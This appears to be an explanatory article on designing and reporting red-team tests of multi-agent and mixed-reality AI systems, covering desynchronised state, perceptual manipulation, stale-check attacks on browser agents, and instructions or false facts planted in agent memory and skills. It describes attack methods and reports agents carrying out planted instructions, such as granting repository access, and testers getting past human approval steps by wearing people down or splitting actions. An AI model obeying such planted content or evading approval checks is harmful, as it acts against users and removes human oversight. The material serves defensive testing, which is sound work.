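# Red-teaming multi-agent and mixed-reality AI systems: designing desynchronisation and manipulation tests and reporting the results

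## What desynchronisation and manipulation tests examine

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission or under the rules of a study, to find out how it fails. The attackers may be people or programs. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, which used blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began sending red teams against its own classified systems, and cybersecurity firms later made the practice routine. A bank that hires outsiders to send fake phishing emails to its staff is using a red team. AI developers have since borrowed the term. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines it as organised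 testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of AI developers.

Desynchronisation and manipulation tests are red-team tests of systems in which several participants, who may be AI agents, people wearing headsets, or a mixture, share a task or a scene. The red team causes one or more participants to act on conflicting or false information and observes what happens.

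### Agents, multi-agent systems and mixed reality

Here, an AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it work in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe an agent that plans how to make progress, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and repeats. An agent asked to arrange a conference trip can look up the dates, find the venue and fill in the booking form, whereas a simple chatbot would return one answer and stop. Reid and colleagues add that words such as "plan" describe a pattern of output and do not imply human-like understanding. The same applies to the technical term "belief", used below.

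A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or share data to complete a task. For example, an office assistant might receive a travel request and hand it to a second agent for booking. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) require that at least two separately addressable participants be able to affect one another through messages, shared state, collective decisions or delegated actions. Two agents that run on the same model therefore qualify if one passes work to the other, but agents that never interact do not, however many there are. From consultations with industry, Reid and colleagues report that in mid-2026 organisations seldom built this kind of coordination on purpose, the main exception being coding tools with teams of worker agents. However, agents working for different employees may already interact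 through documents, calendars and code that they all edit.

Mixed reality places virtual objects in the user's view of the physical surroundings. *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks*, by Cheng, Tian and colleagues, uses the term for virtual content either embedded in the scene or laid over it, and includes augmented reality. The best-known example is the phone game Pokémon Go. The player sees a creature standing on a real pavement, and since 2019 several players in one place have been able to see the same creature at once. These devices now use language models too. *Evil Vizier*, by Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), describes Meta's AI glasses, whose wearer asks a question aloud and hears an answer that draws on the surroundings.

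### How information travels from the world to the user

*That Doesn't Go There* (Slocum, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains what can go wrong when many people rely on one virtual scene. In its example, a construction company marks its digging sites with virtual signs that workers see through their glasses. The information passes through several stages, and at each stage two participants can end up with different versions.

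The tests first examine the physical scene and the sensors that record it: cameras, satellite positioning and motion sensors. Two devices rarely record the same thing. One worker's camera may capture an open trench, and another's may capture it after a colleague has filled it in. An attacker can widen the difference by altering the scene or the sensor readings. Each device then extracts visual features from what it recorded and estimates its own position. An error in that estimate moves every virtual object that depends on it, so two workers see the same sign in different places.

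Tests also examine the shared state, the record of the task or scene that several agents, devices or people rely on. In augmented reality, Slocum and colleagues define the shared state as a map of visual features together with the virtual objects placed on it, usually stored on a cloud server. A device writes to it by sending a key (information about a location, such as camera images) and a value (the coordinates of a virtual object, such as a sign). Another device sends its own key and receives the objects placed at that location. In an office, the equivalent might be a calendar, a task list or a body of code. Versions diverge when a write arrives late, when it is stored at the wrong location, or when a reader keeps using an old copy. Slocum and colleagues found that the systems they studied accept most keys and cannot check whether the sender is actually at the location.

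An agent in a mixed-reality system receives a reduced version of the scene. In the systems that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, the device sends the language model a query containing text, images or a description of the scene. When the user looks at a trench, the model may get only a list of labelled objects. Some systems call the model only when the user asks, while others call it in the background at intervals or whenever new objects appear. The scene can change between calls. If the agent passes its result to a second agent, the second agent receives only what the message includes.

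The last stages are the display and the user's action. The answer returns as an overlay or as speech. One headset may draw an object that another leaves out, or cover a real object with a virtual one. When the worker then digs, this changes the physical world and what every sensor records next, so the effects of an error in one pass through the chain can become part of the input to the next.

### Desynchronisation and manipulation

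Desynchronisation is a condition in which participants act on different versions of the same task, interface or scene. The clearest formal treatment comes from software engineering. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SyncMind*, consider an agent that starts work on shared code at time *T<sub>i</sub>* and finishes at *T<sub>k</sub>*, while a human colleague changes the code at some moment *T<sub>j</sub>* in between. They write *S<sub>k</sub>* for the true state of the project at the end and *B<sub>k</sub>* for the agent's "belief state", meaning the picture of the project from which it works. The agent is out of sync if any one of three conditions holds:

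- it lacks an update made between *T<sub>i</sub>* and *T<sub>k</sub>*;
- *B<sub>k</sub>* ≠ *S<sub>k</sub>*;
- work based on *B<sub>k</sub>* fails to achieve its purpose in *S<sub>k</sub>*.

The definition applies to people as well as agents, and it doesn't require false content. The colleague made an honest change that the agent missed. Because any one condition is enough, the term covers cases that differ greatly in seriousness. An agent that misses an edit to a file it never uses meets the first condition, but the missed edit doesn't affect its work. A red team should therefore report which condition it created and which one it measured.

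Guo and colleagues compare one participant's view of the world with the world's actual state. A test with several participants must also compare their views with each other. If two participants hold different versions of the same fact, at least one of them must be wrong, but participants who agree may both be wrong because they missed the same update. The comparison should cover only facts that both participants need, since an electrician and a plumber may properly see different layers of the same building plan.

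*The Gatekeeper Knows Enough* (2025) uses the phrase "state desynchronization" for a mismatch between an agent's understanding of the system it works on and the system itself. It proposes keeping a single authoritative representation of the system. The agent proposes a change to this representation, and the system either validates and carries out the change or leaves the representation as it was. This deals with stale private copies but offers less protection against a false entry that passes validation, because everyone who relies on the representation then receives the same false information.

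Manipulation means supplying content in order to steer an agent or a person towards the attacker's goal. In mixed reality, Cheng and colleagues study "perceptual manipulation attacks", in which virtual content alters what users see, hear or feel to influence their judgement and actions. Their example is a driving application that lays the wrong signal over a traffic sign, so that the driver slams on the brakes. They acknowledge that an application might do this by accident. The harm could be identical, but it would not count as manipulation under the definition used here. Yang and colleagues note that even truthful reports can steer a group of agents to a false belief. An attacker could do this by forwarding only the favourable inspection results.

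Desynchronisation and manipulation can each occur without the other. Suppose a supervisor moves a digging sign at noon, but one worker's glasses have lost their connection and show the old position until one o'clock. The workers are desynchronised, though nobody has tried to mislead them. Now suppose an attacker writes a "dig safe" sign above a buried pipe, a case that Slocum and colleagues describe, and every pair of glasses loads it. The workers are all in danger even though they see the same sign. A tester who only compared the displays would miss this problem, so the test must also check the sign against the pipe plan or the ground.

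An attacker can also use manipulation to cause desynchronisation, or desynchronisation to make manipulation work. If an attacker falsely tells one of two agents that its half of the job has gone to someone else, the two end up working on different versions of the task. An attacker might also hold back the notice that an order has been cancelled, then send the purchasing agent a reminder to pay. The reminder works only because the agent's record is out of date.

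Agents can also come to agree on a falsehood without an attacker. Reid and colleagues describe a slow drift in which agents adapt to each other's outputs until their shared terms and records no longer match the facts. This is partly why a test needs a comparable run without the attack.

### Three relations that can fail

The first relation is between agents. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks an office assistant for a flight to Sydney and a hotel for two nights. The assistant accurately passes this on as plain text, but the request doesn't specify a departure airport or cabin class. Most of the booking agent's requests come from executives at head office, so it fills the gaps with the values that usually suit them and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Here one organisation owns both agents and can at least reconstruct the error. In *Seven Security Challenges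 That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) consider agents with different owners, such as disaster-response robots from separate agencies or supply-chain agents from rival firms. They argue that an agent that behaves well alone may leak secrets or break its owner's policy after a message from an untrusted peer. Each organisation also keeps its own logs, so there may be no one who can trace the cause.

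Tests of the link between a user and an agent examine whether what the user intends and sees agrees with what the agent perceives and does. This agreement is called user-agent alignment here, and it is much narrower than the alignment of AI with human values. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker hides code in a third-party software package that a developer adds to a headset application. The code cannot stop the user's question once the application has sent it, but it can change the question's context, for example by adding text to the query or altering the virtual scene. The user can then ask a sensible question and get a plausible but wrong answer. A shopper could get the wrong calories or price for a product in plain view, or miss an allergy warning that a virtual object has covered.

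People who share a scene also depend on one another because they talk and point as if they all see the same thing. "Dig to the left of the sign" is a safe instruction only if both workers see the sign in the same place. Workers can look at the ground and ask, which agents often can't do, but experiments are needed to find out whether workers actually do this.

In a deployed system, an error may pass from one of these relations to another. For example, one agent's faulty handoff may appear as an overlay, and the person who sees it may give a colleague instructions based on it. Few published studies have tested AI agents and headset users in the same experiment, and most of the evidence covers one relation at a time.

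### Why testing each component can miss the failure

Majumdar and colleagues distinguish red teaming the model from red teaming the whole system around it, and argue that current practice concentrates too heavily on the model. In the travel booking, for example, a tester who examined each agent alone would find that the assistant's summary was accurate and the booking agent's defaults were usually right. The error lies in the handoff, and no one compared the ticket with the contractor's original request. Similarly, the server stores the false "dig safe" sign without altering it, and the glasses display it correctly.

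Yang and colleagues classify how interaction contributes to a failure by asking what would happen if the relation between the participants were absent. An inherited failure would remain largely unchanged. An amplified failure would still be possible, but interaction makes it more likely, wider in reach, longer-lasting or more damaging. A composition-induced failure appears only when participants or steps combine, as when harmless fragments of a prompt form a harmful one. The question does not apply to a fourth kind of failure, such as collusion or vote rigging, because the property at stake exists only between participants. Component tests are well suited to inherited failures, but they can miss the scale of amplified failures and cannot produce the other two kinds.

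Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, model an agent as a program that repeatedly asks a computer to run other programs, and call it unsafe if it ever requests a dangerous one. They conclude that safety is not compositional, meaning that agents that are provably safe alone can still behave unsafely as a group. Certifying each agent separately therefore cannot, in general, replace testing the group. The result comes from an idealised model and does not show how often real systems fail in this way.

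Component tests are still necessary. Yang and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of treating a failure in a multi-agent setting as proof that interaction caused it. Without component test results, a red team cannot tell whether interaction contributed to the failure.

### The three tasks of the practice

The red team first designs the attack, using a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. From this it decides which link in the chain to alter and who will receive the altered version. It then runs repeated trials to estimate how often the attack succeeds. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and people differ from one another, so a single failure shows that something can happen but very little about how often. The team reports the result as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack met a criterion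 fixed in advance.

Reports can easily overstate what a test showed. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes red teaming as one phase in a broader testing process and cautions that a system that has been through it is not necessarily both safe and secure. Failures also support only limited conclusions. A failure in a test of two agents exchanging travel requests is evidence about those agents and that form of handoff, but not about how often a worker in AR glasses would dig in the wrong place.

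## Choosing the claim, the attacker and the comparison

### From a worry to a testable claim

The managers of a hypothetical chemical plant worry that their new AI system might send a technician to the wrong valve. The system has two agents. A planning agent decides which valve the technician should close and records the decision in a shared plan. An assistant in the technician's headset receives updates to the plan and answers spoken questions. During a job, the planning agent changes its decision from valve A to valve B. If the update reaches the assistant late, the assistant may still direct the technician to valve A.

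A red team can't test this worry as it stands, because almost any assistant will name the wrong valve under some circumstances. The team first has to settle six things:

- the system version: the one now installed, with its current models, prompts, tools and permissions;
- the users: technicians trained on the headset;
- the attack: someone delays the update to the assistant by two minutes;
- the harmful outcome: the assistant directs the technician to A after the planning agent has changed the valve to B;
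- the conditions: routine maintenance, with one technician and a network that otherwise works normally;
- the decision: whether to make the assistant reread the plan before every valve instruction, which would slow down its answers.

The testable claim is then that, under these conditions, the delay makes the assistant direct technicians to A more often than it otherwise would.

People often leave out the decision, but it determines how large an effect the test needs to detect. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, recommends in its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) that risk managers, lawyers and security staff agree on performance thresholds. The plant's managers might agree to require the reread if the delay raises the rate of wrong directions by at least five percentage points. They don't need the test if they would require the reread whatever the result.

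### Describing the attacker

The threat model starts with the attacker's goal, which here is to get the technician to close valve A. An attacker who only wanted to halt the work would also be satisfied if the assistant refused to answer. The plant's criterion counts a refusal as safe, so a test for that attacker would need a different criterion.

The next field is what the attacker knows. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of its online guide to AI threats, shows why this matters with a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The model is not public, so the tester assumes that the attacker cannot inspect its internals. Probing it from outside produces no harmful error. But the threat model describes an experienced machine-learning expert with several days to spare, so the tester trains a similar model on a database of horse photographs and looks for images that fool the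 copy. Some of these also fool the original, and one would cause unacceptable harm. If the threat model had described a less skilled attacker, the tester would have stopped earlier and passed the system.

Teams should be cautious about assuming that an attacker knows little. In many of the most damaging attacks that informed Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the red team first had to learn how the target worked, and often did so just by asking the system. In the valve test, the attacker knows the plant's procedures and can recognise a plan update but has not seen the assistant's prompt.

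The point of entry is where the attacker gets into the system, in this case the message service between the planning agent and the headset. The red team can skip breaking into that service by running an "assumed-breach" test, which assumes the attacker already has access. OWASP suggests this may be more useful than testing from outside when a system is closely tied into an organisation's work. The result applies only to attackers who already have access, and the plant needs separate evidence about how likely they are to get it.

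The team also has to specify what the attacker can read and change. The valve attacker can see that an update is passing and hold it back, but cannot alter its contents or interfere with the shared plan. The outcome is uncertain because the assistant can still look up the plan before it answers, and the test will measure how often it does. If the attacker could block the plan as well, the assistant would have no way to learn about valve B, and the test could only show whether it admits that its information may be old.

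Timing matters more in desynchronisation tests than in most others. Suppose the attacker holds the update for two minutes, and thirty seconds after the change the technician asks which valve to close. If the technician had asked three minutes after the change, the update would have arrived. A report that mentions only a "two-minute delay" therefore omits when the technician asked.

The last field is the number of attempts. An attack with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, since 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a failed one may alert the defenders or teach the attacker something. OWASP advises limiting the search for inputs that fool a model to the effort that the relevant attacker would be able and willing to make. The valve attacker gets one attempt per trial.

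### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A red team can use a fixed list of attacks prepared in advance, or an adaptive attacker, who adjusts each attempt based on the system's earlier responses. A fixed list is cheap to run, and the team can run it again on next month's version and compare the results. But a developer who knows the list can block those particular attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

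Recent research on language models has generally found that defences that stop most attacks on a fixed list do much worse against an attacker who adapts to them. A low attack success rate on the list is therefore weak evidence about a determined attacker. Adding automatic variations, such as synonyms or unusual text encodings, strengthens that evidence only a little. OWASP notes that tools for producing these variations are widely available, so resisting them mainly shows that a system can withstand attackers who make no effort. OWASP also warns that a safeguard that holds in the first turn of a conversation may fail by the tenth, and recommends testing single messages and longer exchanges separately.

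Adaptive tests also have a drawback, because their results depend on the attacker's skill. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, examined PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026). PyRIT can send a fixed set of prompts or use a second language model to rewrite its prompts after each refusal. The evaluators found that attack quality varied with the model that wrote the attacks, and that many established models refuse to write them at all. They also found that PyRIT tests one target at a time, does not support tests of coordination between agents, and can monitor what a model writes but not which tools an agent actually uses. A team that wants to delay a message between two agents would have to build much of the test itself.

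To measure how much adaptation helps, the team should give the adaptive attacker and the attacker using a fixed list the same access and the same number of attempts. Otherwise an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts may beat a fixed list of ten just because it had more attempts.

The valve test uses a fixed attack, the same two-minute delay in every trial. An adaptive attacker might learn when technicians usually ask their questions and time each delay accordingly. A low failure rate in the valve test would be weak evidence that the system can withstand that attacker.

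### Choosing tests from a list of known failures

Lists of known failures can help a team find attacks it would not have thought of. Microsoft's AI Red Team published one for agents in April 2025, based on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling with other companies and its own early experience. In June 2026, after another year of attacking deployed systems, it revised the list and added seven categories. The table below describes each one and gives a question the plant's team might ask about its own system.

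| Category added by Microsoft | What happens | A question for the valve system |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, tool or prompt template from outside carries instructions that alter the agent's behaviour | Who can edit the description of the tool that looks up the plan? |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that resemble part of the task redirect the agent's final goal | Could a note in a work order make the planning agent favour production over safety? |
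| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or false permissions, and the coordinating agent doesn't check | Does the planning agent verify who asks it to change a valve? |
| Computer-use agent visual attack | An agent that operates a screen follows instructions in an image that looks harmless to people | Could a sticker in view of the headset's camera have a similar effect? |
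| Session context contamination | Data planted early in a session biases later steps, none of which looks suspicious alone | Does a false remark about valve A still affect answers an hour later? |
| MCP or plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the protocols that connect models to tools, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Can another connected tool override the plan lookup? |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, prompt structure or rules for human approval | Will the assistant tell a user when it does and doesn't reread the plan? |

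Microsoft recommends asking, for each category, whether the failure could occur in the system, under what conditions, and whether any safeguard would detect or prevent it. The team can use the answers to build a coverage matrix, a grid of failure categories against parts of the system, and mark the tests it has planned. Microsoft wants red teams to cover all seven new categories, though it describes the taxonomy as a tool for threat modelling rather than a compliance checklist. If the plant's agents load no outside plugins or tools, the team can record that and spend its time on other tests.

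In the year of testing, the failure that Microsoft's testers exploited most consistently was that human approval steps could be bypassed, which was already on the 2025 list. They wore people down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to review. In several tests, an attack that began with outside content led to a serious outcome with no human involvement after someone had started the agent. These findings are a reason to test approval steps early. But Microsoft reports frequency only in phrases such as "very high frequency", without counts of attempts, so a team cannot use the findings to estimate how often its own approval steps would fail.

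None of the seven new categories describes a truthful update that arrives late. Session context contamination comes closest, but it involves an attacker inserting misleading data, whereas the plant's assistant works from an instruction that was correct when it received it. A team that chose its tests only from these categories could miss the valve attack. The team also needs to trace information through its own system, from the planning agent to the technician, and ask what would happen if each message were late, missing or false.

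### What OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance advise

OWASP divides red teaming into model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and runtime behaviour analysis. The valve test belongs mainly to runtime behaviour analysis, which includes interactions between AI outputs, people and connected systems. OWASP advises organisations to begin planning with the applications that matter most to their business or handle sensitive data. It also uses four questions from the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough.

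The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) deals only with agents. It has twelve threat categories and gives test requirements, steps and example prompts for problems such as excessive permissions, altered memory and faulty coordination. It covers whole workflows and dependencies between agents as well as single models. When the Alliance applied the guide to PyRIT, it chose test cases for their relevance to real threats, their coverage of known risks, and their mix of single messages and longer exchanges. It included cases in which two malicious agents work together. For each scenario, it recorded the route of attack, the risky behaviour it expected and the criteria for judging the response.

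The OWASP guide is more useful than the Cloud Security Alliance guide for deciding which system to test and who has to agree on the thresholds. Once the team has chosen a system with agents, the Cloud Security Alliance guide is more useful for writing scenarios. Agreement between the two organisations is not independent confirmation, because the Cloud Security Alliance produced its guide with OWASP's AI Exchange project.

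OWASP's testing chapter, from the same project, has the most specific advice on preparation. The team should list every agent, tool, data source and external input, and identify where trusted parts of the system meet untrusted ones. It should also set a minimum level of coverage before it starts and report any threat category it did not test. The plant's team, for example, would have to report that it tested a late update but not a forged one.

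### The control condition

Suppose the assistant names valve A in one attacked trial out of ten. The delay might have caused none of these errors, because the assistant might confuse the two valves just as often when the update arrives on time. OWASP raises this problem for generative AI in general, noting that when a model is right a little over 90% of the time, testers need a way to tell its ordinary errors from the effects of an attack.

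As a control, the team runs the same scenario, with the same change of plan and the same question, but lets the update through at normal speed. It applies the same criterion to both conditions and subtracts the control rate from the attack rate. The red team's interception software should stay in place during the control trials and forward the update immediately. Otherwise, part of the difference could come from the software itself, which might slow down or reformat every message. Some mixed-reality studies have weak controls, which makes their effects harder to interpret.

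Control trials also show whether the system works without an attack. OWASP advises testers to confirm that safeguards work under normal conditions before attacking them, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a safeguard failed under attack or never worked. If the assistant often names valve A even when the update arrives on time, the system is faulty even without an attack.

The team also needs to check that the attack took place. In the valve test, the logs should show that the update reached the assistant two minutes late. If a software fault made it arrive on time, a correct answer doesn't show how the assistant handles the delay. OWASP gives a similar example for a system that searches company documents. The tester gives one group of employees access to a document and then checks that a search by someone outside the group doesn't return it. An empty result might mean that the access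 rules work or that the system never loaded the document, so the tester first confirms that a member of the group can find it.

The two conditions should differ in one factor. If the red team delays the update and also makes its wording vaguer, it cannot tell which change led the technician to valve A. It could run four conditions: no change, the delay alone, the vague wording alone, and both together. The combined condition matters because vague wording might cause an error only when the update is also late and the assistant has to answer at once, without time to ask the planning agent what it means. The plant's managers are deciding what to do about delays, so their team tests the delay alone.

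### Running order, advance registration and stopping

The plant's team writes 40 scenarios, which differ in the layout of the pipes, the names of the valves, the reason for the change and the wording of the technician's question. Running one scenario 400 times would give a precise answer about one pair of valves but little information about others. The team runs each scenario five times with the attack and five times without it, to allow for randomness in the assistant's answers, for a total of 200 attacked trials and 200 control trials. In both conditions, each trial runs in a simulation, uses a recording of a trained technician asking the question, and ends two minutes after the change of plan. The test therefore measures where the assistant directs the technician, not whether a real technician would obey.

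A computer should choose the order of the trials at random. If the team ran every control trial on Monday and every attacked trial on Tuesday, a software update on Monday night could produce a difference that looked like the effect of the attack. The team can shuffle the 40 scenarios and then the ten runs within each one, so that any slow change in the network or the model tends to affect both conditions about equally. This works only if the team resets the assistant's memory between trials, because information stored from the last run may lead the assistant to predict the change to valve B.

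Before the first trial that counts, the team should write down the claim, the scenarios, the conditions, the success criterion, the number of trials and the planned analysis. It can give a dated copy to someone outside the team or deposit it in a public registry. This practice, called preregistration, is meant to stop people from choosing a success criterion after seeing the results to make the attack look more or less successful. For example, the plant's team decides in advance to count it as a failure if the assistant says "valve A" and corrects itself ten seconds later, because the technician may already have acted. The team also needs a rule for answers such as "A, unless the plan has changed".

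Red teams also need freedom to explore, and registering a test in advance still allows this. The team can try different delay lengths on practice scenarios, choose one, and then run the registered test on 40 scenarios it has not used. With an adaptive attacker, the team cannot list the attacks in advance, but it can register the number of attempts, the feedback the attacker receives and the criterion for success.

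The plan should also include a stopping rule. Suppose an attack works in 10% of trials. A team that runs trials until the first success, then divides one by the number of trials, will report a rate of about 26% on average, because a lucky success in the first few trials produces a very high figure. The opposite error is to stop after a long run of safe trials because the system seems sound. The plant's team commits to all 400 trials, whatever the early results. It will stop early only if the test threatens to affect the working plant, and will then report how many trials it completed. It will repeat a trial if the equipment fails, but whoever decides to repeat it must do so without seeing the assistant's answer.

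## Testing agents with outdated information and altered messages

### Acting on an old check

The two-minute delay in the valve test can do harm only because the assistant acts on information it learned earlier. Programmers call this fault "time of check to time of use". A program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts as if it hadn't. Operating systems have had this problem for decades. On a UNIX-like system, a program with high privileges might check that a user is allowed to read a file and then open the file by name. An attacker who can rename files between the two steps can give that name to a different file, and the program will open that one instead. The usual remedy is an atomic operation, which combines the check and the use in a single uninterruptible step.

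Agents have the same gap, and theirs can last many seconds because a language model has to work out the next action in between. Suppose a user tells an agent that operates a web browser to buy a plane ticket if it costs $600 or less:

1. The agent captures the page, which shows a price of $500.
2. The language model takes about ten seconds to choose the next action.
3. Meanwhile, the page raises the price to $700.
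4. The model chooses to click "buy", which was correct for the page it received.
5. The browser carries out the click, and the user pays $700.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the fault precisely. They write *s<sub>c</sub>* for the state of the page at the check, *s<sub>u</sub>* for its state at the use, and Bind(*a*, *s*) for the element or value that action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. The agent is vulnerable when

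*s<sub>c</sub>* ≠ *s<sub>u</sub>* and Bind(*a*, *s<sub>c</sub>*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s<sub>u</sub>*).

The second condition excludes harmless changes. If only an advert at the foot of the page changes, clicking "buy" still buys the same ticket at the same price. Guo and colleagues define an out-of-sync agent more broadly, so an agent that missed any update would count.

Researchers have published little on this fault in agents. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) sorted 39 papers by the mechanism they mainly address and placed only two in this category. But the fault does occur in real products. Rashidi describes a flaw, since patched, that let older versions of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code run a project's code before the user had said whether they trusted the project.

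### How many tasks contain a gap

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, asked how often ordinary office tasks give an attacker this opportunity. They started with AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office software. They removed the tasks designed for a different kind of attack and those that need only one tool call, which left 66. They then read through the correct sequence of tool calls for each task and marked the task as vulnerable if an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call depended on it being unchanged. By this standard, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable.

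The figure shows that the opportunity is common, but it doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed, because Lilienthal and Hong labelled the sequences by hand and did not change any data while an agent was working. A calendar has the same gap whether one person or fifty people edit it, but a change is much less likely to fall in that gap when there is only one editor.

They also tried three defences:

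- Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans with a gap reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions, and only 14% in the plans the agent actually produced.
- Joining two tool calls into one reduced the average gap in the workplace chat tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

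With all three defences in place, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks out of 66. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why the starting figure is 12% when they had found a gap in 55 of 66 plans, or report whether the agents still completed their tasks. Task completion matters most for the joined tools, which save time by removing the step in which the model reads the first result. If an agent has to check a balance before deciding whether to pay, someone must build that decision into the joined tool.

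### Web pages that change before the click

Jiang and colleagues went further and made the change while the agent was working. Their attacker owns a web page that the agent visits and can schedule updates to it, but cannot modify the agent, its model or its instructions. The page must also keep working normally for human visitors. They built nine pages that update at fixed times and added five real sites whose content changes on its own, including the home pages of Amazon and eBay. Sometimes the layout changes, as when a subscription pop-up covers the link to an article. In other cases, data such as a ticket price changes, or something such as a one-time password expires.

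Ten open-source agents each went through all 14 cases. Seven failed every case. The other three withstood all five layout changes but failed the remaining nine. The difference came from how the agents click. The seven aim at a position on the screen, so the click lands on whatever now occupies that position. The three refer to the element itself, such as a particular link, and if the link has gone, the click usually just fails. Referring to the element doesn't help when the link is still there but the price has changed.

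The main comparison records one outcome for each agent and case, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often. Jiang and colleagues kept the tasks simple to attribute failures to the page change, but they report no runs in which the page stayed the same. Some cases are also very hard to pass. Two of them require the agent to report a price that updates every few seconds, and an out-of-date value counts as a failure. An agent that needs 5 to 15 seconds for each step will nearly always fail, whether or not anyone is attacking it.

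Their defence watches the page while the model chooses an action and checks for changes immediately before the click. If something relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested it on one agent, a sample application from OpenAI, running each case ten times and counting it as failed if any run went wrong. The agent failed all 14 cases without the defence, even when its instructions warned about page updates, and none with it. The defence added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

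A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the last check and the click. Jiang and colleagues assume that the agent's planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between *a* and *b* seconds. An attacker who schedules one update then has a probability of at most *w*/(*b* − *a*) of hitting a gap of *w* seconds. For planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, this is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. An update scheduled at 13 seconds succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and one scheduled at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds succeeded in 3 of 1,000. Real planning times aren't evenly spread, so the formula is only a rough guide, and an attacker who could predict them more closely would succeed more often.

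The larger drawback may be needless interruptions. In every test case the page changed in a way that mattered, so a defence that cancelled every click would also have prevented every failure. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that routine updates, such as new adverts, can trigger unnecessary alerts, but they don't count these alerts or report how often the defended agent finished its task. A red team testing such a defence should include pages with harmless changes.

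### Content that takes effect in a later request

In the tests described so far, the agent acts on old information within seconds. An agent that keeps records between requests can also act on false information long after reading it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, call this a "Sleeper Attack". In the planting stage, the agent reads the attacker's content during an ordinary task, perhaps on a web page, and stores it without doing harm. In the trigger stage, a later, harmless request leads the agent to use the stored content, which achieves the attacker's goal.

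Li and colleagues tested three places where content can persist: the current session's history, a separate memory, and a library of "skills", which are reusable notes on how to do a type of task. They wrote 474 base cases and ran each one four ways, once as an attack within a single request and once with each type of storage, for 1,896 test instances. The table shows the average attack success rate across seven models.

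| What the attacker plants | Single request | Session history | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to do something harmful | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction to get missing details from the user and then do something harmful | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

How often a model followed planted instructions in single requests poorly predicted how often it followed them in stored content. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 carried out a planted instruction in 3.7% of single-request cases and none of the session-history cases, but in 35.2% of memory cases. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed these instructions less often than DeepSeek-R1 within a single request (6.2% against 17.9%), but much more often when they were stored as skills (92.6% against 57.4%).

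False facts probably work so well because the agent doesn't have to obey a suspicious instruction. In one simulated case, a user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent used the right tool but deleted the wrong product, because it took the product number from a record that the attacker had altered. A tester who checked only which tool the agent used would have missed the failure. In the single-request version, the model asked for confirmation before deleting anything.

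Li and colleagues used a different fixed template for each combination of attack and storage type, so part of the difference between columns may come from the wording. The results in the second row also depend on how the user behaves. In one run, the user asked for nearby coffee shops, and the agent asked for the ID of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator. The user, played by a language model, supplied both, and the agent gave the collaborator access before listing the coffee shops. A real person might have questioned why the agent needed those details.

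The study also measured planting and triggering separately. When the attacker planted a harmful instruction in memory, the agent stored something in 84.1% of runs, but the attack succeeded in 32.4%. For two models, Li and colleagues took the cases in which the agent had stored the content without causing harm and sent another triggering request in a new session. For Qwen3.5-Plus, one of the two, the success rate among instructions stored in memory rose from 41.0% to 85.6%. A red team that stopped after the first request would have recorded many of these cases as safe.

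Li and colleagues added unrelated requests between planting false facts and triggering them, up to a total of 20 interactions. The success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% for false facts in the session history, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% for those stored as skills.

The most effective of three defences inspected incoming content and blocked unsafe entries before the agent stored them. It cut the average attack success rate across four models from 31.8% to 16.4%. Users can't rely on poor performance on ordinary tasks to detect a successful attack. Under attack, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash completed almost the same share of these tasks (65.2% and 66.0%), but the attacks succeeded in 55.6% of cases against Gemini and 11.2% against Qwen.

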